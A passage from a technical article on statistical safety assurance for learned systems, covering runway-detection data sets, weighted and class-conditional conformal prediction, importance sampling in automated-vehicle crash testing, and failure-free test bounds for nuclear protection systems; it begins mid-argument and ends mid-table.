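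Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a combination shows only that somebody has exercised it, not that the system behaves correctly there. They compare coverage with a classic account of software faults, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a combination meets only the first of these conditions. Even if the system answers correctly on a combination's only data point, its failure rate within that combination could still be as high as 95 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A useful guarantee for each combination would take far more data.

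They also acknowledge that weighting all bins equally can direct effort towards situations that hardly ever occur. Software engineers have long made the same complaint about partition testing. The grid also divides up the inputs, but a neural network may treat two distant inputs almost alike or two neighbouring ones very differently.

Most of the reduction from 55 million combinations comes from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice, so a full score would apply only to encounters with a level intruder. It also wouldn't show that anyone had tested each geometry after each kind of previous advice, even though that advice affects what the system recommends next. Stefani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and a complete grid over all five variables would be much larger.

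### Runway images and the bound calibrated on them

Researchers in runway detection have computed a conformal bound from images that engineers designed around an operational domain. A vision-based landing system finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image around it, locates the runway's corners and works out the aircraft's position from them. If the crop cuts off part of the runway, the later steps can fail.

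Public images for this task were scarce, so in *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built a data set, mostly from Google Earth. They first defined the domain as a cone of positions and attitudes in front of the runway. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its intended touchdown point, up to 4 degrees to either side of the centreline, and within set ranges of descent angle, pitch, roll and yaw. The runway has standard markings and is fully visible, and the images show daylight and clear weather.

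The ranges determine which images belong to the domain, but the team still had to decide how often to sample each part. They took the centre of each range and added Gaussian noise, so positions near the middle of the cone are the most common. The number of images per runway was a compromise, because thousands would be too similar and a few dozen would leave out edge cases. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, about 451 for each. The test set has about 2,300 images. Most are synthetic images of 79 other runways, about 28 for each, and 103 are hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

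Cappi and colleagues later checked this data set for the two properties. For completeness, they plotted the aircraft positions, which spanned the cone, and mapped the airports to show varied terrain and runway types. For representativeness, they compared the training set with the test set and found similar distributions of runway size and position in the image. They state that this comparison assumes the test set faithfully represents the domain. It shows that LARD's training and test sets resemble each other, which they would do even if neither resembled any airline's landings.

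Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) added the bound in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They trained two standard object detectors on LARD and used conformal prediction to widen the predicted boxes until they contained the whole runway at a chosen rate. They tolerated a miss rate of 30 per cent for the whole box and calibrated each of its four sides separately at a quarter of that, 7.5 per cent, because the box's miss rate can be no higher than the sum of the four sides' rates.

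Widening the boxes by an average of only 7 to 12 pixels per side raised the detectors' accuracy from about 1 per cent to between 53 and 57 per cent, on a score that accepts a box only if it contains the entire runway. The widened boxes contained the runway in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of the evaluation images, more than the guaranteed 70 per cent, probably because dividing the miss rate by four is cautious.

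Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the test conditions. Their paper is unclear about exactly which images they used for calibration, but the images came from LARD. The bound therefore holds for another image drawn in the same way as the calibration images, and several features of that draw differ from service:

- Each synthetic runway has roughly the same number of images. In service, a runway's share depends on its traffic.
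- Positions and attitudes follow the designers' Gaussian noise. In service, they depend on wind, pilots and air traffic control.
- At most a small minority of the images come from a real camera. In service, all of them do.

The last difference is the largest. Real frames make up about 4.4 per cent of the LARD test set. If the calibration images had the same mix, the earlier limit on a class's miss rate, a/p, would be 0.30 ÷ 0.044, or almost 7. A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so the 70 per cent guarantee would still hold if the widened boxes failed on every real image. The detectors may well do much better than that, but the guarantee is not evidence that they do.

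*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), from the makers of the original data set, says that the first version's way of sampling the cone leads to unrealistic landings, which make it difficult to judge how a model would perform in real operation. The first version also had only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic.

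The second version has around 110,000 images from five image sources and covers 260 airports, which the team selected from the 300 busiest. It divides the approach into three segments by distance, with tighter limits on roll as the aircraft gets closer. Within each segment, the team drew ten positions per runway uniformly from the permitted ranges. Between 6,000 and 4,500 metres from the runway, roll can be up to 30 degrees to either side, so about two thirds of the draws in that segment exceed 10 degrees. That is probably a much larger share than in airline service. The busiest runway also has the same planned number of images as the quietest.

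Both versions are meant to span a landing domain, but the first concentrates its draws in the middle and the second spreads them evenly. The same detector would probably get a different conformal threshold from each, and neither domain definition shows which threshold is right for an airline. The new generator makes a better answer possible because it also accepts external flight paths, including those that aircraft broadcast by radio. Images generated along recorded approaches could reproduce real positions and attitudes, although the images themselves would still be synthetic.

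### What a full grid establishes

Full scenario coverage is still worth requiring. It means that testers have run the system at least once in every class of scenario, as defined by the chosen bins, so they will probably find any failure that affects an entire class.

Arguing for coverage of the whole operational domain doesn't involve any claim about how often each scenario occurs in use, and the more careful proponents recognize this. EASA assigns the distribution to a separate requirement, and Stefani and colleagues deliberately exclude likelihood from their measure. People make the frequency claim later, when they present a bound computed from the finished data set as a miss rate in service.

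Filling gaps makes this mistake easier to make, because every case that engineers add to an empty class moves the data set further from the mix of cases that occurs in use, unless that class was already under-represented. A maker can avoid the problem by using the added cases for testing but not for calibration. It can also calibrate on them, provided it records how many cases each class received and corrects for the excess with measured exposure rates.

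## The case for reweighting a catalogue to field exposure

Correcting the catalogue's mix with measured exposure rates takes only arithmetic. The maker keeps every case and weights it by q/p, where q is its class's share in use and p is that class's share in the catalogue. This reduces the influence of classes the engineers oversampled and increases that of classes they undersampled.

Reweighting is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Finding the true answer is the expensive part of making a calibration case, because someone has to measure the distance to the truck with a better instrument or mark the runway by hand. Exposure data need no true answers, only a record of each case's class. A maker can therefore build one catalogue, include as many hard cases as the engineers like, and reuse it for another city or season by changing the weights.

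### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani and colleagues worked out how to use such weights in conformal prediction. In the ordinary method, the n calibration scores and the unknown new score each carry the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The weighted method makes these probabilities unequal:

mass of calibration case i = wᵢ ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new)

Here w_new is the weight of the new case. Its mass follows the same formula, but its score is unknown, so the method conservatively sets that score to infinity. To find the threshold, the maker adds up the masses of the calibration scores, starting with the smallest score, and stops at the score where the total reaches 1 − a. Equal weights give the same threshold as before.

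Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why the correction works. Suppose we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. If they all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the new one, but if the new case comes from a different mix, each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight.

The two-class example shows where the proportion comes from. The catalogue is half dry days and half wet nights, while the rainy city has 20% dry days and 80% wet nights. Suppose someone draws one case from each and gets one dry day and one wet night. The probability that the wet night came from the city is proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for the dry day it is proportional to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The wet night is therefore four times as likely to be the city's case. Its weight, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, is also four times the dry day's weight, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

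Only the ratios between weights matter, because a constant factor cancels in the formula for the masses. A maker who knows that wet nights are four times as common as dry days doesn't need to know how many of each the vehicle meets in an hour.

With exact weights, the guarantee is again at least 1 − a, under two conditions. First, the catalogue must give some probability to every kind of input that occurs in use, since otherwise q/p would involve division by zero. Second, only the mix of inputs may change, and the relation between an input and its true answer must stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For scenario classes, the second condition is the earlier requirement that the cases within each class match.

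In the experiment with aircraft wing sections, Tibshirani and colleagues found that weighting raised statistical coverage under the changed mix from 82.2 to 90.8 per cent. They used the exact weights, so the result confirms the method but doesn't show that anyone can measure a real mix. Statistical coverage also varied more between random splits, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size.

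### Weights for scenario classes

When inputs are continuous, the weight is a function that has to be right everywhere. With K scenario classes it is only K numbers, and Bhattacharyya and Barber used this to simplify the procedure and to prove a much better guarantee for weights that contain errors. Their group-weighted version works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases into the K classes and count the cases in each, n₁, n₂ and so on.
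2. Take each class's share in use, q₁, q₂ and so on, from exposure data. The shares must add up to 1.
3. Divide each class's share equally among its cases, so that every case in class k has a mass of qₖ/nₖ. If a class has no cases, place its whole share at an infinite score.
4. Add up the masses from the smallest score upwards, and take as the threshold the score at which the total reaches 1 − a.
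5. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no larger than the threshold.

The system doesn't have to recognise the class of the new case, since the threshold is the same for every class. That is useful for a vehicle that can't reliably distinguish a wet road from a dry one.

The theorem takes the class counts as fixed. It assumes that the cases in each class are independent draws from that class's distribution, that the new case falls in class k with probability qₖ and then follows the same distribution, and that the maker chose the score function beforehand. Then

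statistical coverage ≥ 1 − a − (largest value of qₖ/nₖ among classes with at least one case).

The counts can take any values, so engineers can fill the catalogue to a plan. The last term arises because the sample is finite. Replacing one of the nₖ cases in class k with a new case from that class would change the weighted distribution of scores by at most qₖ/nₖ, so the threshold can't depend much on any single case.

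In the 240-class example, 12 common classes share 95 per cent of use equally and 228 rare classes share the rest. A catalogue with one case in each class would have full scenario coverage, but a single case would represent each common class, which accounts for 7.9 per cent of use. For a tolerable miss rate of 10 per cent, the theorem would guarantee only 82.1 per cent statistical coverage, a loss of 7.9 percentage points from 90 per cent. With 80 cases in each common class and one in each rare class, 1,188 in all, the loss falls to 0.1 percentage points.

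Bhattacharyya and Barber constructed a worst case for this loss, in which all classes are equally common and the one with the fewest cases determines the threshold. With five classes, a target of 80 per cent and a single case in the smallest class, statistical coverage is 70 per cent. They consider this case unlikely in practice. For makers who want the full 1 − a, they give a corrected version that lowers the tolerable miss rate for a new case in class k from a to a − qₖ/nₖ. This removes the loss but requires the system to identify the class of each new case.

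A maker seldom knows the shares in use exactly. Suppose instead that it has m independent cases from the field, with a class recorded for each but no true answer, and uses the observed shares. For calibration cases drawn at random, Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that

statistical coverage ≥ 1 − a − 1/(m + 1) − (average of the largest observed share in use ÷ nₖ).

The same argument applies to fixed class counts. With 999 field cases, estimating the shares lowers the guarantee by at most 0.1 percentage points, whether there are two classes or 240. This holds even though 999 cases can't give accurate shares for 240 classes, because the guarantee is an average over possible field samples as well as calibration sets, and errors in individual shares largely cancel in that average. The new case is also exchangeable with the m field cases, and adding it to them would change the observed shares by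 at most 1/(m + 1) in total variation distance.

Earlier theory was much more pessimistic. According to Bhattacharyya and Barber, a bound by Lei and Candès (2021) subtracts half the average error in the weights. For equally common classes, that error grows roughly with the square root of K/n. If a maker adds a new class for every ten new cases, the loss therefore persists however large the catalogue becomes, whereas under the newer theorem it eventually disappears.

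Part of the improvement comes from calculating the catalogue's shares from the calibration cases. If a class happens to have more cases than expected, each case gets less weight, which offsets the excess. In a simulation with five classes and 100 calibration cases, shares from a separate data set of the same size tended to give too little statistical coverage, while shares from the calibration set's own counts did not. A maker with a finished catalogue already has those counts.

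The formula requires field cases to be independent draws from the deployment mix, which is harder to achieve than it looks. For example, a thousand cases from one foggy week aren't a thousand independent draws from a year.

### The two-class example after weighting

For the rainy city, the weighted threshold is the solution of

0.2 exp(−t) + 0.8 exp(−t/3) = 0.10,

which is 6.25 metres instead of 4.94. The miss rate in the city returns from 15.6 to 10 per cent. The same catalogue, with other weights, also serves the dry region.

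| Mix | Weights, dry day / wet night | Threshold | Dry-day misses | Wet-night misses | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue, 50/50 | 1 / 1 | 4.94 m | 0.7% | 19.3% | 10% |
| Rainy city, 20/80 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 6.25 m | 0.2% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Dry region, 90/10 | 1.8 / 0.2 | 2.72 m | 6.6% | 40.4% | 10% |

These values are for a very large catalogue. With 1,000 cases of each class, every dry-day case in the city's calculation has a mass of 0.0002 and every wet-night case 0.0008. The theorem then guarantees 90 − 0.08 = 89.92 per cent statistical coverage. If the maker estimates the 20/80 split from 5,000 field cases, the guarantee falls by a further 0.02 points.

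In the city, the correction makes the prediction sets 27 per cent wider, which is warranted because most driving there is on wet nights. In the dry region, it removes the excess width that came from oversampling wet nights.

The correction also raises the dry region's wet-night miss rate from 19.3 to 40.4 per cent, because wet nights are only a tenth of that region's mix. Anyone who drives there mainly on wet nights is therefore worse off.

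In practice, the reweighted result depends on how fine-grained the measured exposure rates are, how much evidence remains when a few cases carry most of the weight, and whether the cases within each class match those in the field.

### Why the catalogue must include every class

Since weighting can't fill an empty class, scenario coverage gains a definite role in the statistical argument, which it lacks in the unweighted method.

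Suppose the catalogue had no wet nights. An ordinary conformal calculation would return a threshold of 2.30 metres with no sign of trouble, and the system would miss 39 per cent of cases in the rainy city. The group-weighted calculation assigns an infinite score to the 80 per cent share of wet nights, so no finite threshold can reach 90 per cent. The prediction set then contains every possible answer, so it always includes the right one but is useless, and the maker learns of the problem before anyone drives.

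In general, let u be the combined share in use of all classes with no calibration cases. If u is at most a, the threshold is finite and equals the one that an ordinary weighted calculation on the remaining classes would give for a statistical coverage of (1 − a)/(1 − u). This coverage is higher than 1 − a because the method counts every case in the missing classes as a potential miss. If u is larger than a, the threshold is infinite.

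Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that no other method can avoid this without further assumptions. If the true answer were, for example, 500 metres in every case from the missing classes, the calibration data would look exactly as they do now, so the method would produce the same prediction sets. To keep its coverage guarantee, it would then have to include 500 metres with a probability of at least u − a. The same applies to every other number, so the average width of the prediction set is infinite. The only remedies are to collect cases from the missing classes or to assume something about them, such as that they resemble their neighbours.

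How much a gap matters therefore depends on its share in use, and the percentage for scenario coverage can be misleading. In the 240-class example with a tolerable miss rate of 10 per cent:

- A catalogue that lacks 12 of the rare classes has a scenario coverage of 95 per cent. Those classes make up only 0.26 per cent of use, so the remaining classes need a statistical coverage of 90.24 per cent instead of 90.
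- A catalogue that lacks two of the common classes has a scenario coverage of 99.2 per cent. Those two make up 15.8 per cent of use, and the threshold is infinite.

A small gap in coverage is tolerable only because a 10 per cent miss rate is high. If the maker wants a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, five missing rare classes are too many, since together they make up 0.11 per cent of use. The lower the miss rate claimed in a safety case, the closer the catalogue has to come to full scenario coverage.

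If makers leave out the missing classes and rescale the other shares to add up to 1, they always get a finite threshold but lose the protection. For equally common classes, Bhattacharyya and Barber show that the guarantee then falls by (1 − a) times the missing share, on top of the usual loss for small classes. The same reasoning applies to unequal shares, and for the catalogue without the two common classes, this loss would be 14 percentage points.

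Full scenario coverage also helps when the future mix is unknown. A catalogue with gaps may be good enough for one city but useless for the next, where a missing class is common. If every class has members, a finite threshold exists for every possible mix of those classes, provided the catalogue has enough cases for the chosen miss rate. This is the best argument for combining the two kinds of work, because filling the grid makes the correction possible and the exposure data determine what it should be.

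### The same correction in driving tests

Engineers who simulate crashes have used this correction for years, under the name importance sampling, because crashes are so rare. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, calculate that American drivers in 2013 covered about 530,000 miles for each crash the police recorded, which is 38 years of driving for an average motorist. To estimate the rate of an event to within 20 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence, a tester simulating ordinary traffic has to run the simulation until the event has happened about 41 times.

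In importance sampling, the tester samples dangerous situations more often than they occur in natural traffic, then weights each crash by the probability of its situation in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one lane change in 1,000 is a dangerously close cut-in, and the tester makes half of all simulated lane changes close cut-ins. Each close cut-in then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. This is the same q/p as before, except that p is now the frequency in the test instead of the catalogue. If 1,000 simulations produce 25 crashes, all in close cut-ins, the estimated rate is 25 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one crash in 20,000 lane changes.

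Zhao and colleagues say they were the first to use importance sampling to create test scenarios for automated vehicles. They took their natural rates from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which recorded everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Ninety-eight of its cars had the necessary cameras and recorders, and these captured 403,581 cases of another vehicle moving into the lane ahead. The gap was closing in about 174,000 of them. The team described each of these by three quantities: the speed of the vehicle changing lanes, the gap behind it, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They fitted a probability distribution to each quantity.

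They then skewed the distributions of the gap and the time to collision towards more dangerous values. The ideal distribution would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability, and a single test would give the exact crash rate. But constructing it requires already knowing that rate, so the team approximated it by repeated search. They simulated a batch of lane changes, picked out those that ended badly, moved the distributions towards them and simulated another batch.

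The vehicle under test was also a simulation, with adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on a 2011 Volvo. The study compared the distance that natural driving would take with the distance driven in the skewed simulation for the same precision:

| Event | Natural driving | Skewed simulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the vehicles come too close) | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
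| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

For conflicts, skewing and reweighting reduced the number of simulated lane changes by a factor of 16, from 5,900 under the natural distribution to 364. Much of the total gain came from leaving out the driving between relevant lane changes, which occurred once every 7.64 miles. The study needed that exposure rate to convert a risk per lane change into a risk per mile.

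### From single manoeuvres to traffic

A lane change can be described with three quantities, but traffic with dozens of vehicles, each choosing a manoeuvre every second, has thousands, and skewing them all would make the weights very uneven. Feng, Yan and colleagues avoided this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) by skewing very few of them. At each moment, their simulation estimates how likely each manoeuvre by each nearby background vehicle is in natural driving, and how likely it would be to cause a crash. If any manoeuvre is both possible and dangerous, the program picks the most critical vehicle and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. Otherwise, the background vehicles all drive naturally. The program adjusted less than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres near the vehicle under test.

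The natural behaviour came from the Ann Arbor recordings and a second Michigan project with 108 drivers. To estimate the accident rate to within 30 per cent, the method needed 87,400 tests of 400 metres for one simulated vehicle and 23,200 for another. Natural traffic would have needed 44 million and 141 million, about 500 and 6,000 times as many. For the second vehicle, Feng and colleagues also compared five types of accident separately, and the weighted rates matched those from natural traffic.

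To preserve the support, the method has the selected vehicle draw its manoeuvre from the natural distribution instead of the dangerous one with a set probability, for example one half. Every manoeuvre that occurs in natural driving can therefore still occur in the test, and at that setting no single adjusted manoeuvre can have a weight above 2. A catalogue builder could do something similar by taking half the cases from a road sample and half from a list of hard ones.

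Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the hand-built rules with a neural network that learns when a background vehicle should do something dangerous. Its training reward depends on the precision of the resulting crash estimate, and it learns only from the moments that matter for safety. In simulated highway traffic, crashes occurred in about 3 in 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in natural traffic, so each crash had an average weight of about one twenty-thousandth. After weighting, the rates for the different crash types matched those in natural traffic within the precision of the comparison. The method needed about 2,100 times fewer tests than natural traffic, and about 2,400 times fewer on a model of a real German roundabout.

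The team also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, received simulated traffic through its sensors' software. The crash estimates reached the required precision after about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Reaching that precision with natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track.

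Feng and colleagues state that reweighting is valid only if the test gives some probability to every situation that can occur in natural traffic and can lead to a crash. This condition is slightly weaker than full scenario coverage, because the test may omit situations in which a crash is impossible. For a learned system, though, a tester rarely knows in advance which situations those are.

Both studies use "unbiased" to mean that the weighted results agree on average with simulated natural traffic. Whether that simulated traffic matches real roads depends on the driving data behind it. The 2021 data came only from highways in daylight, on dry surfaces, at 20 to 40 metres per second, so a crash rate weighted with them applies to that kind of driving. The 2023 study varied only traffic and road layout. To include weather, it suggests first collecting large amounts of natural driving data.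 Testers can simulate rain without such data, but they can't weight the results until someone has measured how often it rains on the roads in question.

In importance sampling, the tester chooses the test distribution so that crashes get small weights, which makes the estimates more precise. A ready-made catalogue may lack this advantage, because its maker has to accept whatever weights result from the plan and the city. In the rainy city, the hard class gets the large weight, which makes the estimates less precise.

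### Work since 2025

The Michigan group's *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the division of labour to independent testing, proposing two tests for any automated vehicle. The Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving licence test, takes the vehicle through predefined scenarios, such as following another car or reacting to a cut-in, each at several levels of risk, and records whether it crashes. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle into simulated natural traffic with occasional dangerous manoeuvres and uses importance sampling to estimate how often it would crash in its operational design domain.

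Liu and colleagues argue that predetermined scenarios alone are insufficient and that justifying large-scale deployment requires an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate. They still keep the fixed scenarios, both to test basic competence in each skill and because learned systems also fail in ordinary situations. They cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The pass rate on the competency test is an average over the mix of scenarios its designers chose, and only the second test, which estimates the overall crash rate, produces a rate that applies to actual use. The proposal thus uses a scenario catalogue for much the same purpose as EASA's completeness requirement does, and estimates frequencies through a separate procedure with its own data.

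Other researchers would prefer to do without frequencies because natural driving data are expensive. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of scenario space that dangerous scenarios fill, regardless of how often each one occurs. The paper argues that this gives approximately the same result as crash rates for comparing highly automated vehicles. It also shows that the crash rate is a sum over the same dangerous set, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

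A volume may be enough to rank two similar vehicles, but it can't be converted into crashes per mile without the scenario probabilities. Even the ranking can fail when the vehicles have different weaknesses. If one is dangerous only when leaving a parking space and the other only at accident sites, the two volumes could be equal while the vehicles' crash rates in delivery work differ greatly.

The correction has mostly not yet been put into practice on public roads. Test drivers can seek out difficult routes, and it seems natural to count a hard mile for more than an easy one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce the amount of test driving, finds that importance sampling is common in scenario-based tests, but finds no work that calculates how many fewer miles a maker has to drive if the route is especially challenging.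 This is probably because a simulator's operator sets the test distribution and knows it exactly, while a test driver who chooses a busy junction at rush hour gets whatever traffic is there. To weight those miles, the maker would have to count how often each scenario class occurs both on the test routes and in ordinary service.

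## The case for bounding each scenario class separately

A maker who cannot measure how often each scenario class occurs in service can make the error bound hold in every class. The bound then holds for any mix of those classes in deployment, so the safety case doesn't need exposure rates.

The proof takes two lines. If no class has a miss rate above a, then

miss rate in use = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … ≤ q₁a + q₂a + …

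= a × (q₁ + q₂ + …) = a,

because the shares in use add up to 1. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, apply the same argument to data from several sources, such as hospitals. A prediction set that is valid for each hospital's patients is valid for any mixture of them.

Bounding each class separately also protects people whose driving is unusual. Reweighting the two-class catalogue to the dry region left people who drive there mainly on wet nights with a miss rate of 40.4 per cent. With a separate bound for wet nights, that rate would be 10 per cent. The maker could also demand a lower miss rate in the classes where a miss is most likely to kill someone.

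### Calibration class by class

The maker sorts the calibration cases by class and runs split conformal prediction separately on each class. If class k has nₖ cases, its threshold is the score in position ceil((nₖ + 1)(1 − a)) among that class's scores. In use, the system identifies each new case's class and applies that class's threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues present this as a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, a general method for groups that may depend on the input, the true answer or both.

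The rank argument still works within a single class. If new wet-night cases are exchangeable with the wet-night cases in the catalogue, a new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among their scores. The number of dry-day cases in the catalogue doesn't affect this, so engineers can fill the classes in any proportions.

In the two-class example, the dry-day threshold solves exp(−t) = 0.10, which gives 2.30 metres. The wet-night threshold solves exp(−t/3) = 0.10, which gives 6.91 metres. The table compares these with the reweighted thresholds and shows what happens when a maker uses one region's weights in the other.

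| Method | Threshold, dry day / wet night | Miss rate in the rainy city | Miss rate in the dry region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted to the city | 6.25 m / 6.25 m | 10% | 1.4% |
| Reweighted to the dry region | 2.72 m / 2.72 m | 33.6% | 10% |
| Separate thresholds | 2.30 m / 6.91 m | 10% | 10% |
| One threshold, safe for every mix | 6.91 m / 6.91 m | 8.0% | 1.1% |

Separate thresholds needn't make the prediction sets much wider. In the city their average width is 5.99 metres, slightly less than the 6.25 from reweighting, and in the dry region it is 2.76 metres instead of 2.72. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) reports a similar result from simulations that grouped the data by true label. Separate calibration and exact reweighting gave sets of similar average size when the group proportions changed, but separate calibration gave larger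 sets than the ordinary method when the proportions stayed the same.

The last row of the table is for a system that can't tell which class it is in. Yang and Jin's basic method for that situation takes the union of the prediction sets for all the classes, which is safe because it always includes the set for the right class. If every class uses the same score, the union is the set with the largest threshold, here 6.91 metres. The vehicle then uses its wet-night margin of error on dry days too, when that margin would miss only 0.1 per cent of cases.

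Recognising the class can be difficult. With a shared threshold, Taylor and colleagues' object detector exceeded its limit of 20 per cent missed objects in fog. When they calibrated it separately for fog, rain, sand and snow, it missed 18.8 to 19.4 per cent in each and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But this method works only if the weather is known, and the team's attempts to estimate it from the camera alone did not isolate fog. Separate thresholds also brought misses back within the limit at night, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so a bound on misses can hold in every class while the detector is close to useless in some of them.

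Setting a separate threshold for each group can matter more than better training. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which most waterbirds appear over water. In one setting with a shared threshold, the prediction sets contained the right answer for 89 per cent of all images but only 51 per cent of waterbirds on land. Across the study's settings, the choice of training method changed statistical coverage in the worst group by up to 36 percentage points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate ones. With separate thresholds, coverage in the worst group averaged 86 to 88 per cent against a target of 90 per cent. They attribute the remaining gap to sampling noise, since the lowest of four noisy figures tends to fall below their average.

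### How many cases each class needs

A class has a finite threshold only if the required position is no higher than nₖ. This means that (nₖ + 1)(1 − a) ≤ nₖ, or

nₖ ≥ (1 − a)/a.

Bounding the miss rate at 10 per cent in every class requires at least nine cases per class, and bounding it at 0.1 per cent requires at least 999. A class with fewer cases has an infinite threshold.

| Number of classes | Cases for a 10% miss rate | Cases for a 0.1% miss rate |
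|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1,998 |
| 240 | 2,160 | 239,760 |
| 76,416 | 687,744 | 76.3 million |

The last row uses the number of relevant combinations that Stefani and colleagues found for the VerticalCAS collision avoidance system. It might be practical to generate 76 million cases with a simulator that supplies the true answers, but people could not label that many runway images by hand. Reweighting needs far fewer cases. In the 240-class example, it needed only one in each rare class, because a class that makes up a tiny share of use can add little to the overall miss rate.

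These counts are minimums, and a class that only just meets them gets an erratic threshold. According to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), the statistical coverage that a given calibration set achieves follows a beta distribution, a result statisticians already knew from classical tolerance regions. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that, with ten calibration cases and a target miss rate of 10 per cent, the true miss rate for the class has about a 10.7 per cent probability of exceeding 20 per cent.

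Larger samples have the same problem when the target is strict. With 999 cases and a target of 0.1 per cent, the threshold is the largest of the 999 scores, and the true miss rate has a 37 per cent probability of exceeding the target. Among 76,416 classes, about 28,000 would have miss rates above the target, and about 500 would have miss rates above 0.5 per cent. The guarantee for an arbitrary mix of classes is an average over possible calibration sets, which qualifies the claim that exposure rates drop out. A vehicle that spends most of its time in one of the classes above the target will miss more cases than the target allows.

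Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, give a stricter procedure, which makes all the bounds hold at once with a chosen confidence. Their classes are the possible true answers, but the same count applies to scenario classes. For K classes and a confidence of 1 − d, a finite threshold requires about

ln(2K/d) ÷ (−ln(1 − a))

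cases per class. With 76,416 classes, a miss rate of 0.1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 14,900 cases per class, or 1.1 billion in total. The number of classes affects the count per class only through its logarithm, so a catalogue of 240 classes would still need about 9,200 cases in each.

Pooling similar classes reduces the amount of data needed for each class. Ding and colleagues grouped image categories with similar score distributions into clusters and calculated one threshold per cluster. On four image data sets with 100 to 1,000 categories, this typically gave better results than either a single threshold or a separate one for each category. However, the exact guarantee applies only to each cluster as a whole. Categories with too few cases to cluster get the threshold for the pooled data, with no guarantee of their own. In a scenario catalogue, these would be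 the rare classes that engineers most wanted to bound separately.

### Failure-free tests of a protection system

Engineers who test nuclear protection systems have a related method that partly uses exposure rates. A protection system shuts down the reactor when a measurement such as temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. Each occasion that requires a shutdown is called a demand, and demands fall into classes by type of incident. At the Sizewell B power station in England, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The standard calculation assumes that the tests have the same mix of demands as operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived a bound for cases where the two mixes differ.

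Let mₖ be the probability that the system fails on a demand of class k, nₖ the number of tests of that class, and 1 − d the confidence, so that d is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose that no test fails. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. The probability of passing every test is the product of (1 − mₖ)^nₖ over all classes. This is at most exp(−(n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …)).
2. Rule out any failure probabilities that would make a clean record less likely than d. Those that remain satisfy n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + … ≤ ln(1/d).
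3. The failure probability in use is q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …, which equals (q₁/n₁) × n₁m₁ + (q₂/n₂) × n₂m₂ + …. This is at most the largest q/n times the sum in step 2.

The result is

failure probability in use ≤ (largest value of qₖ/nₖ) × ln(1/d).

In the worst case, all the failures that testing could have missed are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. If the tests match operation, every q/n equals one divided by the total number of tests, and the formula gives the standard result. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by the largest value of q/p, where p is a class's share of the tests and q/p is the class's weight in reweighting. For tests split 50/50 and the rainy city's 20/80 mix, this factor is 1.6, so 3,000 tests give the same bound as 1,875 tests that match operation.

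Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests of five classes, which had 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500 tests. If operation has the same mix, the 95 per cent bound is 0.001. Suppose the share of the class with six tests rises from 0.002 to 0.102 and the share of the largest class falls by the same amount. The formula then gives (0.102/6) × 3.0 = 0.051. The exact calculation gives 0.040. The results differ because the exponential in step 1 is a rough approximation for a class with so few tests. Both are at least 40 times the original bound, although the system and its test record are the same and every class has been tested.

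Extra tests can restore the bound:

| Extra tests | Where the 0.1 of probability goes | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | The class with six tests | 0.040 |
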